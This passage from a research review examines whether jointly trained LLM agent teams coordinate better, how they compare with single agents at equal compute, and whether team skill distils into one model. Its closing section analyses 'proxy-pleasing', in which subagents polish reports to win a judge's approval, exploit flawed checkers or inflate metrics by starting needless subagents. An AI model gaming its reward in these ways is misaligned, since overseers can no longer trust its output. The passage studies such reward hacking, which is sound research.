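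Cooperation may also depend on whether an agent's partners learn at the same time. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) first examines this in a simple game without language models. Over several turns, two players each choose to collaborate or work alone. Working alone brings a higher reward at first, but once both players have collaborated often enough, each earns the top reward of 1 on every later turn.

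In the simplest version there are two turns, and the players need to collaborate together only once. Let s be the reward for a turn spent working alone, c the smaller reward for a turn spent collaborating, and p the probability that the partner collaborates. Collaborating on the first turn is the better choice if

(1 − s) × p ≥ s − c

If s is 0.5 and c is 0.3, collaborating earns at least as much as working alone when p is at least 0.4. Against a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time, collaborating earns 0.3 + (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.95 on average, while working alone earns 1.0. An agent trained with this partner learns to work alone. Two agents that learn together can settle on collaborating, which earns each of them 1.3.

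In the two-turn game, whenever the payoffs lead two learning agents to collaborate, collaboration is also the better choice against any fixed partner that collaborates at least half the time. The game is therefore not a general argument against training an agent on its own. The games of 10 and 20 turns give more support to joint learning. In those, an agent facing a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time, while two agents adapting to each other collaborated much more often.

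In the language-model experiments, each agent answers a problem, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a majority vote decides the result. A separate model, the verifier, scores each answer by estimating how likely it is to be correct. An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the team's average score on each later turn. If later turns count equally, an answer that scores 0.4 and is followed by team averages of 0.6 and 0.8 earns (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. An agent can therefore earn reward for a wrong answer that helps its teammates find the right one.

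Park and colleagues trained a 3.4-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with the untrained version, both in teams of three. The table shows accuracy on a type of problem left out of that training. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
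| ANLI | GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| ANLI | GSM8K | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Discussion eventually made the untrained teams worse and the trained teams better. As a control, Park and colleagues also tested the trained model without discussion, and it did no better than the untrained one (61.1% against 60.9% on GSM8K, for instance). This suggests that the model had learned to use its teammates' answers, rather than getting better at mathematics.

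The researchers also tested different rewards. In 5.3% of cases, agents trained without a special incentive abandoned a right answer that most of their teammates shared. A bonus for following a correct majority, with a matching penalty for leaving one, cut this to 2.7%. This is a small result about one kind of failure, but here the researchers measured the failure directly. Rewarding agents for persuading others of a right answer did not help.

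Imitation worked much less well. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,280 of the best discussions between untrained agents, and accuracy fell by about 11 points at both the second and third turns. The distillation step in amplify-and-distill copies a group's final answers, not its discussions, so this result isn't direct evidence against the method. But it suggests that good examples of teamwork may not be enough to teach a small model to work in a team.

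MAPoRL compares joint training with separate training only in its simple game. Its language-model experiments compare joint training with no training and with imitation. They therefore don't show that language models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately, although Zarov and colleagues cite MAPoRL for that claim and Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, describe it in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues' Plan-Path experiment is better evidence for language models because it included separately trained roles.

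MAPoRL also covers few of the 14 failures. Every agent sees the whole problem and all the earlier answers, and nobody divides the work, so an agent can misuse a teammate's answer but can't misunderstand an assignment or withhold private information.

### How Avalon-M1's organisations changed

All of those failures are possible in Avalon-M1, because a CEO hires specialists who see different parts of the work. Zarov and colleagues tracked how the organisations' behaviour changed during training. They did not use Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, so the last column of the table shows which failures each change might remedy.

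| Behaviour | Early | Late | Failure it might remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% | Missing or incomplete checks |
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software builds | about 1% | 11% | Ignored input, drifting off the task |
| Opening plans that split a build by component | 71% | 36% | Duplicated work, parts that don't fit together |
| Opening plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% | Missing or incomplete checks |
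| Teams in which a specialist plans or offers help | 10% | about 60% | Withheld information, unasked questions |

A message counted as a peer review if it evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. As reviews became more common, verifiers, reviewers, critics and similar roles grew from 13% to 26% of job titles. But a review makes up for a missing check only if it tests the right thing. The chess program in Cemri and colleagues' collection had also been through a review phase. Zarov and colleagues give examples of reviews that identified real bugs, but the 67% figure doesn't measure how many did.

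The lead engineers made about twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest, so they were not managers in the usual sense. The other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another teammate's. This gives everyone one version of the program to work from, which should make it harder to build parts that don't fit together, but it also means a lead's mistake can affect the whole team.

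In one example of good information flow, the lead of a team building a chess engine told the CEO that the engine passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests. The lead also sorted the remaining failures into three areas and named the specialist working on each. From that report, a CEO can tell what is unfinished and whom to ask. Zarov and colleagues offer it as an illustration, but they don't measure whether reports became more complete during training.

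Offers of help also became more specific. Late in training, one specialist in a betting task looked in the shared files for a model that a teammate was supposed to be building, found nothing, and asked how the work was going and whether the teammate needed help. A similar question might have prevented the failure in Cemri and colleagues' login example.

Large teams still seemed to spend too much time on messages and meetings at the end of training. Over the last 50 training steps, organisations with one specialist spent 12% of their working time on coordination, and those with eight spent 30%. But when Zarov and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the highest-scoring large teams spent only 15% to 20%. This is a correlation, and teams may coordinate more when a task is going badly.

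### Other explanations for the changes

Besides training on a shared reward, Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists could explain several of the changes. A CEO that must hire eight specialists for a program that one could write has to find work for the other seven, and testing, reviewing and offering help are natural choices. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a second model without the penalty.

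The rising time limit is another possible cause, because it gave organisations more time to produce at least one review or offer of help. It can't explain the whole increase in reviewing, since the number of tokens that agents wrote and read for reviews also rose, from 900 to 2,900 per hour. Zarov and colleagues don't report an hourly rate for offers of help, so the rise in those from 10% to about 60% is harder to interpret.

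The supervised examples from GLM-5.2 may also have contributed, and so may the model's original training data, which describes many human companies with lead engineers and code reviews. The early figures in the table already include these influences, so the influences alone can't explain the later changes. But reinforcement learning may only have made existing habits more frequent. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that their system imposes a CEO from the start.

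Some of the counts depend on language models as judges. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite that shares only its name with Yang and colleagues' training method, found such judges unreliable. Different judges given identical inputs and definitions sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong in a team's work. A judge identified Avalon-M1's peer reviews and classified its opening plans. People who audited the plan labels agreed with 95% of them, so the change in plans is fairly secure. So is the rise in lead roles, because it comes from job titles.

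Hierarchies can also form without further training. Zarov and colleagues describe a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which a hundred agents with only messaging tools worked on mathematics in Lean, a computer-checkable language. About a dozen of them became sub-leads between the main lead and the rest. The same model's team stayed flat when building a knowledge base. The model's weights didn't change during either task, although its earlier training may have included teamwork. A capable model can thus adopt a hierarchy to suit the task, so a hierarchy is not by itself evidence that joint training taught it.

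Even if these explanations are right, the organisations clearly behaved differently after training. On held-out software benchmarks, the share of plans that split the work by component fell from 62% to 17%, and the share of lead roles on one of those benchmarks rose from about 2% to 8.2%. It is less certain that the shared reward caused these changes, because Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison. They also did not count failures, so it is unclear whether the new behaviour prevented any.

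### When training one agent upsets another

Some teams coordinate no better after training, and some coordinate worse. Under shared credit, LEAD-RL's subagents wrote fewer helpful reports, and ReMA's reasoning agent came to contribute less. In a project for a Stanford course, joint training failed to improve the result in one case, and training one agent made its partner less effective in another.

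*When Does Specialist RL Help a Small-Model Multi-Agent Pipeline?* (Karabiyik, 2026) studies five agents that answer questions about long documents. An orchestrator divides the question, an extractor finds the relevant facts, a calculator and a reasoner process them, and a synthesizer writes the answer. Each agent is a 3-billion-parameter model that was first fine-tuned to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

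On questions about company filings, the imitation-trained team scored 46%. Joint reinforcement learning lowered this to 38% with shared credit and to 42% with separate credit for each agent. Training only the extractor raised it to 56%. The test had only 50 questions, so the drop from 46% to 38% is a drop from 23 right answers to 19, which could easily be due to chance. Joint training brought no visible benefit here, but the test is too small to show that it did harm.

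The second case used 100 multiple-choice questions about medical records. Karabiyik rewarded the extractor for matching DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same subquestions. The extractor's average reward rose from 0.39 to 0.53, but the team's accuracy fell from 66% to 57%. The synthesizer had learned from the old extractor's reports and apparently could not use the new ones well. Retraining the synthesizer on the new reports raised accuracy to 63%, and using a larger and cleaner set of examples raised it to 67%.

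With a large, capable model as both orchestrator and synthesizer, the team scored 74% with the new extractor and 70% with the old one. The four-point gap could be due to chance, but a badly damaged extractor should have lowered the score here too. This also supports the explanation that the new extractor's reports were probably no worse, and that the small synthesizer was unprepared for them.

This matters for amplify-and-distill because X changes in every round while H's way of combining answers is supposed to stay the same. Karabiyik's extractor learned from a stronger system's answers to subquestions, which is close to what X does. Better subanswers may not lead to better final answers if whoever combines them is used to a different kind of report. Unlike the synthesizer in this pipeline, a person in H's position could ask a follow-up question.

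### Unfamiliar partners and situations

If training teaches coordination as a general skill, it should also help an agent work with partners it did not train with. MAPoRL's gains carried over to new types of problem and from two agents to three, but Park and colleagues tested the trained model only with copies from the same training.

The evidence from specialised teams is mostly discouraging, because performance fell when researchers swapped agents in the Plan-Path and TeamTR teams. Orchestrators trained alone may transfer better, as the one in E3-ORCH did. Karabiyik's new extractor did at least as well as the old one on medical records when paired with an unfamiliar, stronger synthesizer. On scientific papers, however, the two extractors scored about the same, at 46.9% and 48.1%.

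Strong partners can thus hide a mismatch that weaker ones expose. For networks of agents with different owners, Yuan and colleagues see cooperation with partners the agents weren't trained to work with as an unrealised opportunity. Such cooperation matters less for the copies of X in amplify-and-distill, which all share the same weights. But H is a different kind of partner, and none of these experiments put a person in H's role.

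Zarov and colleagues tested another form of transfer by placing copies of Avalon-M1 in cooperation games outside its training. In the stag hunt, each of eight agents chooses a stag or a hare. The stag brings a larger reward, but only if at least six agents choose it, while the hare always brings a smaller one. Everyone does best if all choose the stag. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end, and the average number of rounds in which the group succeeded fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

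As this happened, the agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed reward and the risk that too few others would join them, but they did not use more selfish language. In a second game, where agents could contribute to a common pool, average contributions rose to 81% of what the agents had been given, fell to 31%, and ended at about half, close to where they had started. When agents could punish one another for not contributing, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

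These games reward each agent separately, whereas Avalon-M1 trained on a reward that all its agents shared, so they don't measure how well it coordinates on ordinary work. The results are still evidence against the idea that training on a shared reward makes agents more willing to cooperate in general. The stag hunt result is particularly awkward because the game has the same basic structure as the one in which Park and colleagues expect agents that learn together to collaborate. Avalon-M1's agents had identical weights and the same best outcome, but they missed it increasingly often because they were unsure what the others would do.

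## Is a trained team stronger than one model, and can one model learn what it does?

Better teamwork helps amplify-and-distill only if the team gives better answers than its members do alone (amplification) and a single model can learn most of that improvement (distillation).

Christiano and colleagues require only that the team be slightly better than one copy of X, because X can then learn from it. The computation used to run the team is then needed mostly during training. But if one model can reach the same answers by working for longer, a developer could train on those answers instead and avoid the problems of coordinating a team. The most informative comparisons therefore give the single model as much computation as the team.

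### Delegation before and after training

Wu and colleagues tested four models on BrowseComp, each with and without subagents: Ling-3-Flash, which they had trained with LEAD-RL, and three larger models that they had not trained.

| Model | Alone | With subagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash, before training | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 |
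| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | +9.1 |

Before training, delegation changed the score by only one point, which could easily be due to chance on this test. The seven-point gain after training is much too large to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning probably contributed little to that gain, since it barely raised the team's score.

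The three larger models gained about as much from delegation without any training in this system, so a model does not need LEAD-RL to benefit from subagents. Their developers may have trained them to delegate, or the models may be capable enough to delegate well without such training.

Web research suits delegation because a question often leaves several candidates to check. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a question describes a 1980s cricket match by details such as an unusual dismissal and its run-outs. The orchestrator found five possible matches and gave each of five subagents one match and the same checklist. Four subagents reported that their match didn't fit, and the orchestrator then checked the fifth itself.

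Wu and colleagues say the runs with and without subagents had the same budget, but they report token use only for the runs with subagents, so the single agent may have used much less computation than the team.

### Avalon-M1 at equal computation

Zarov and colleagues made a stricter comparison by testing each model both in a team and alone. Avalon-M1 with up to eight specialists beat Avalon-M1 alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points over all 16. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse in teams than alone on 12 of the 16, with average losses of 2.7 and 5.2 points. Nemotron 3 Super and Avalon-M1 have the same base model, so the difference between them probably comes from later training. Zarov and colleagues caution that the other two models may have struggled more with unfamiliar tools than with coordination.

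They then gave the single agent more computation in two ways. In the first, the agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents attempted the task independently, and another copy of the model read all eight attempts and chose one. Fourteen benchmarks have results for all four methods. The table shows six of them and the average over all 14.

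| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web-style research) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
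| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software repair) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Most of the organisation's advantage came from extra computation. Zarov and colleagues calculate that a single agent given as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain over the ordinary single agent. They count only the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary agent, which favours the organisation. Over all 14 benchmarks, the figure is about nine tenths.

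Results differed between tasks in ways the averages don't show. The organisation kept a four-point lead on JobBench, where specialists can work on different parts of an assignment. Independent attempts did much better on BrowseComp-Internal, probably because only one of the eight attempts needs to find the answer and the selector can often recognise it. For questions like these, a developer could amplify a model without teamwork.

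Organisations did worst on coding, where eight specialists scored below one agent on both SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Smaller teams sometimes did better, with two specialists reaching 35.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. In a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its starting funds, compared with 23% for the organisation.

The comparison may still favour the organisation. The CEO worked alone in only a fifth of the training attempts, so a model trained alone for the whole run might have been a stronger baseline.

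### The advantage in speed

The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each attempt should take by replaying its log at fixed reading and writing speeds, then adding the recorded time for tools. Over 12 benchmarks, one agent with the same number of tokens took about three times as long as the organisation. A mathematical proof took the single agent 132 minutes and the organisation 48, and a software repair took them 187 and 46 minutes. Eight independent agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, because the selector had to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight.

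These estimates come from a model of computer speed, and real delays could change them. They also depend on the length of the task. On HealthBench, where a trial took less than three minutes, hiring and communication made the organisation take three times as long as an ordinary single agent.

On EdgeBench, where tasks can run for 12 hours, a single agent led at first while the teams hired and planned. Teams limited to two and four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. The team limited to eight finished at 18.1%. Extra time therefore helped the smaller teams slightly, but raising the limit to eight did not help further.

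Speed matters less in amplify-and-distill than when a user is waiting for an answer, because a developer can prepare training examples in advance. It still affects how quickly the developer can complete each round.

### Tokens, time and money

A study of commercial coding agents shows how much the choice of budget can affect a comparison between a team and a single agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) compared one Codex agent with an agent that could delegate to subagents. The task was to write a whole program or library, scored by the share of hidden tests it passed. The NL2Repo benchmark provides only a written specification, while ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run but whose code it cannot see.

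The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

| | NL2Repo, one agent | NL2Repo, team | ProgramBench, one agent | ProgramBench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score after 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Score after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Final score | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
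| Average running time | 27 minutes | 19 minutes | 39 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |

On NL2Repo, the team does better with a 5-minute limit, but one agent does better on a $3 budget. With no limit on time or money, the team ends slightly ahead. The team's early lead depends on how the tests work. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so subagents working in parallel can pass some tests quickly. ProgramBench tests the complete program, which scores nothing until the main agent has connected the parts.

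Across both benchmarks and three generations of the model, subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain on any one task is unpredictable. In a smaller replication with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, subagents added 4.7 points on ProgramBench, at 3.1 times the cost, and none on NL2Repo.

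The gain was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks, and Lyu and colleagues tried to reproduce it without subagents. In one sentence, they told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to try out the existing program before writing its own, and to check its version against the original. This raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by about 50%, while the team raised them by 8.8 points and 275%. The gains were uneven, with medians of only 1.3 points for the single agent and 4.9 for the team. Still, much of the average benefit came from checking more carefully, which one agent can do.

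Single agents with the newest model worked longer before stopping. The team's average gain on the same hard tasks also shrank with newer models, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. If this trend continues, amplification by adding subagents may help less as models improve, at least on tasks of fixed difficulty.

Subagents also start with an empty context. When Lyu and colleagues restarted a single agent every three hours and let it continue from its own code, it progressed faster at first than an agent that kept its old conversation. They then started a new team from the same code. At equal cost, the team scored about the same as the restarted agent when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and roughly 1.5 points lower when both used GPT-6.1 Sol.

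On one task, the team had an advantage that fresh contexts did not explain. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, a tool for viewing differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent even at equal cost. The team had divided its code into 22 files, while the single agent had put everything in one. Better-organised code is a plausible explanation, but there was only one run per set-up.

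Dividing the code can also cause failures. In a case outside the main experiments, a team built an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed information from the interpreter's core, but no agent had connected them to it. The missing connections accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

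These results come from a commercial product that the researchers did not train, so they show what subagents add to a strong model, but not how much a developer could improve the team by training it for this work.

### Why one agent can keep up

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, X the material that a subagent has read, and M its report. If the subagent writes the report using only that material, then

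I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The report cannot contain more information about the answer than the material did, and it will often contain less. An agent that reads the material itself and uses it perfectly avoids this loss. This is a formal version of the critics' point that each level of HCH knows only part of what the level below has seen.

The weak assumption is that the model uses the material perfectly. Real models can miss facts in a long context, in which case a short report may be more useful than the original text. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, or when the team spends more computation. They found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions requiring several steps of reasoning when both had the same number of thinking tokens. They also found that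 problems with standard benchmarks and with the way some commercial models limit thinking can exaggerate a team's advantage.

A second study, *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), changed the agents' prompts instead of their weights. It automatically searched for better prompts for a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The search for the team's prompts could use no more model calls than the search for a single agent's prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the team succeeded on 76.9% and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the WebShop shopping benchmark, the team's average score was 0.185 and the single agent's was 0.245, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

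The search budgets were equal, but when tested on ALFWorld, the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task and still showed no clear advantage. The search left the planner and critic with empty prompts, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. Since no model's weights were trained, the experiment cannot show whether training would have made those roles useful.

Spending more on a team also does not reliably make it better. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Higher spending generally went with better results on mathematics and file downloads, but often did not on five other kinds of task. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. A language-model judge generally rated combining the subagents' results as the weakest part of the orchestrators' work. Combining results is one of H's two main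 jobs in amplification, and doing it badly may limit the team even when the subanswers are good.

### When teams should learn faster

The comparisons so far concern the cost of using a team. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask how many training examples a team needs. They divide a response y to a prompt x into K parts and assign each to an agent with its own weights. If the parts are independent, the reward is

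R = (1/K) × Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ)

so the score rᵢ for each part depends only on that part. If later parts depend on earlier ones, it is

R = (1/K) × Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In the first case, the number of examples the team needs depends mainly on the hardest part. In the second, it depends on the combined difficulty of all the parts, so the team loses much of its advantage over a single model. A report with sections on three unrelated markets is close to the first case, and a program whose modules share data is closer to the second.

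A developer can train agents as if the parts of a task were independent when they are not, but the reward then differs from the real task. Su and Wu show that a large enough difference cancels the benefit of the simpler training. Their theory fits the general pattern that teams do well on research that can be divided and poorly on code whose parts depend on each other. It does not directly cover Avalon-M1 or LEAD-RL, because the agents in each share one set of weights.

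### Does the team's skill move into one model?

After LEAD-RL's full training, Ling-3-Flash scored 66.5% on BrowseComp without subagents, up from 59.0%. The gain could come from distillation, but it could also come from practice at researching alone, since subagents do their own searches during team training. The supervised examples may have helped too. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues would need to train the same model alone on the same questions for as long. They also don't report a score without subagents for the model after only the supervised training.

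Working alone, Avalon-M1 scored 30.6% on ProgramBench, compared with 13.1% for Nemotron 3 Super, which was trained from the same base model. The two models were trained on different data and tasks, so this comparison also does not show that team training improved Avalon-M1's solo performance.

A more direct test is to have a team produce answers and then train one model on them. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with debates between five copies of a large model, usually the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each copy solved a problem, read the others' reasoning and revised its own. The researchers kept reasoning that led to the known right answer, especially where an agent had corrected a mistake after criticism. They then used it to train smaller models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

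They compared three training methods. One imitated the successful reasoning, another used several different solutions to each problem, and the third used reinforcement learning with a model that scored each step. The third gave the most consistent gains.

On average, the trained models improved by 4.8% and did only slightly worse than the full debate. The gains were mostly 4 to 6% on the type of problem they were trained on and 1 to 3% on other types. The trained models also checked intermediate steps more in their answers, as judged by another language model, so they may have learned some of the debate's habits as well as its answers.

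But the teachers were much larger than the students, so the students would probably have learned something from a single copy of the large model too. The nearest comparison is with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts. On GSM8K, self-distillation improved results by 0.99% and learning from the debate improved them by 1.62%. When Luo and colleagues organised the teachers with a method called AgentVerse instead of a debate, an 8-billion-parameter student gained less than 0.4 points on each of two tests. Teamwork itself therefore seems to have contributed little in these experiments.

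Increasing the number of teacher agents from 5 to 10 or 20 helped the 8-billion-parameter student modestly, but the smallest student did not improve and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that it could not absorb such varied and complicated reasoning.

In their pilot study, models trained only on final answers tended to learn patterns specific to the training task and generalised poorly. The original form of amplify-and-distill could have the same problem, because it also trains X on final answers alone. Developers could include H's reasoning in the training examples, but X would then learn the longer process as well as its result.

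AgentArk also relied on known answers to choose its training examples. On questions that nobody can check, the developer would need another way to remove persuasive mistakes. An earlier project, Chain-of-Agents (2025), combined distillation of agent teams with reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues say such methods often depend on team designs or rewards made for particular tasks.

### Repeating the loop

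AgentArk stops after one round. The closest published match to the full loop with language models is probably the method in Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*. It works with a group of models, usually three:

1. The models work together to answer a set of questions.
2. Each model trains separately on the group's answers.
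3. The improved models form a new group and repeat the process.

The researchers ran three rounds by default and tried several forms of collaboration, including debate, sending each question to the most suitable model, and merging the models' weights. Across 15 tests, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%. Over the rounds, the number of problems that neither a single model nor the group could solve fell, while the number that only the group could solve rose, so collaboration still helped after the individual models had improved.

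These results give some support to the idea that a group can teach its members and then build on what they learned. They are weaker evidence on whether improvement continues from round to round, because Feng and colleagues kept the best-performing version from the three rounds. A later round could have made the models worse without lowering the average gain.

The gains did not always come from a stronger teacher, either. On TableMWP, a test of arithmetic using tables, three specialised models averaged 61.9% alone, but their first debate group, which they then learned from, scored only 42.5%. After the loop, the individual models averaged 72.5%. They may have benefited from practice with the question format or from better groups in later rounds, but amplification cannot explain the whole gain.

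Repeated distillation can also make the models too similar to help one another, because every model learns from the same answers. To counter this, Feng and colleagues trained each model on an equal mix of the group's answers, the strongest member's answers and its own. This method did 4.67% better on average than training on the group's answers alone.

The detailed results suggest that using the mixed answers did not preserve much of the difference in ability. The scores of three specialised versions of one model on BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, initially had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When the group sent questions to the most suitable member, the loop reduced this to 0.4 with ordinary distillation and 0.5 with the mixed answers. This is only indirect evidence of lost diversity, because models with similar scores can still make different mistakes. Large differences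 remained among three general-purpose models from different developers.

The loop can also use groups that have already trained together. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) introduced a method that trains models through debate and critique. When Feng and colleagues used this method in their loop, the group's score on TableMWP rose from 76.0% to 79.2%, while the individual models' average rose from 58.9% to 60.8%. The gap between the group and the average individual model therefore grew slightly, from 17.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

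A larger gap for amplify-and-distill is that these groups mostly answer the same question together or choose among their members, rather than dividing a hard question into easier ones. In the 2018 pointer task, each round could double the number of steps the model handled. Debate has no such built-in way to reach harder problems. LEAD-RL and Avalon-M1 do divide tasks, but neither project trained one model on the team's finished answers and then built a stronger team from that model.

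## Does training teach agents to please the level above instead of doing the task?

A developer who trains one model on a team's answers needs those answers to be as good as they look. But reinforcement learning may teach an agent to produce whatever a judge or a higher-level agent scores well instead of what the task requires. This failure, which we can call proxy-pleasing, takes different forms depending on who assigns the agent's reward.

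| Who pays | What earns the reward | How an agent can earn it without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| A higher-level agent or a model acting as judge scores a subagent's report | Approval of the report | Write reports that look right |
| A program checks the team's result, and the agents share the reward | A result that passes | Exploit a flaw in the program, or skip checks that rarely change the result |
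| The developer pays the orchestrator for a measure such as parallelism | A high value of the measure | Raise the measure directly, for example by starting needless subagents |

Many systems mix these rewards. In LEAD-RL, Wu and colleagues reward subagents for the team's checked outcome, but they use a judge's label to set how much of that credit each subagent keeps.

### When a judge scores the report

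Suppose a subagent must report a figure and has time for only one more step. It can check the figure against its source or polish the report with a confident summary and neat formatting. Checked reports are right 80% of the time and polished ones 50%. The judge can't see the source. It accepts right reports more often than wrong ones in both styles, but it is much more likely to accept a polished report than a checked one, whether or not the figure is right.

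| Subagent's choice | Right | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong | Judge's average reward | Average reward from a reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the figure | 80% | 85% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Polish the report | 50% | 95% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge's reward is (0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.35) = 0.75 for checking and (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.85 for polishing. Training on the judge's approval therefore teaches the subagent to polish. It would learn to check if it were trained on a reliable test of the answer instead.

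Giving the subagent time for both steps only partly solves the problem. The judge gives a score of 0.91 to a report that is both checked and polished. Polishing adds 0.16 if the subagent already checks its reports, while checking adds just 0.06 if it already polishes them. Checking would add 0.30 if the reward came from a reliable test of the answer. The judge's reward therefore reinforces polish much more strongly than accuracy.

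A stricter judge could reverse the original preference in favor of checking if it accepted fewer than 55% of polished wrong reports. But the acceptance rate won't stay fixed, because training keeps reinforcing whichever wrong reports the judge accepts.

### Three agents and a weak judge

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Andrew Park's 2026 course project at Stanford, tested this kind of reward on a team of three 8-billion-parameter Llama models that wrote short programs together. The models took turns in a group chat, which their prompts described as private, until one of them submitted the code or they had used eight turns. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model then read the chat and the code and gave a reward between 0 and 1.

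This judge never saw the tests for the code, and its weights stayed fixed. Park ran the tests separately to measure the true pass rate, which had no effect on training. The gap between the judge's reward and the true pass rate shows how much the judge overrated the code.

The teams differed only in how training divided the reward:

- With shared credit, every agent received the full team reward.
- With per-agent grades, the judge also scored each agent's contribution, and each agent received its own score.
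- With counterfactual credit, an agent earned the change in the judge's score when Park replaced its contribution with a new sample and kept the others' fixed.

The baseline was a single agent trained with the same judge. Each version trained for 240 steps on 200 problems, in five separate runs, and then attempted 50 new problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark. The ± figures are standard errors across the five runs.

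| Version | True pass rate | Judge's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared credit | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The team with counterfactual credit solved the most problems, but the judge gave it lower rewards than the other two teams. The gap between reward and problems solved differs between that team and the others, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in this gap between the single agent and the team with shared credit could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that teams please a judge more than single agents do.

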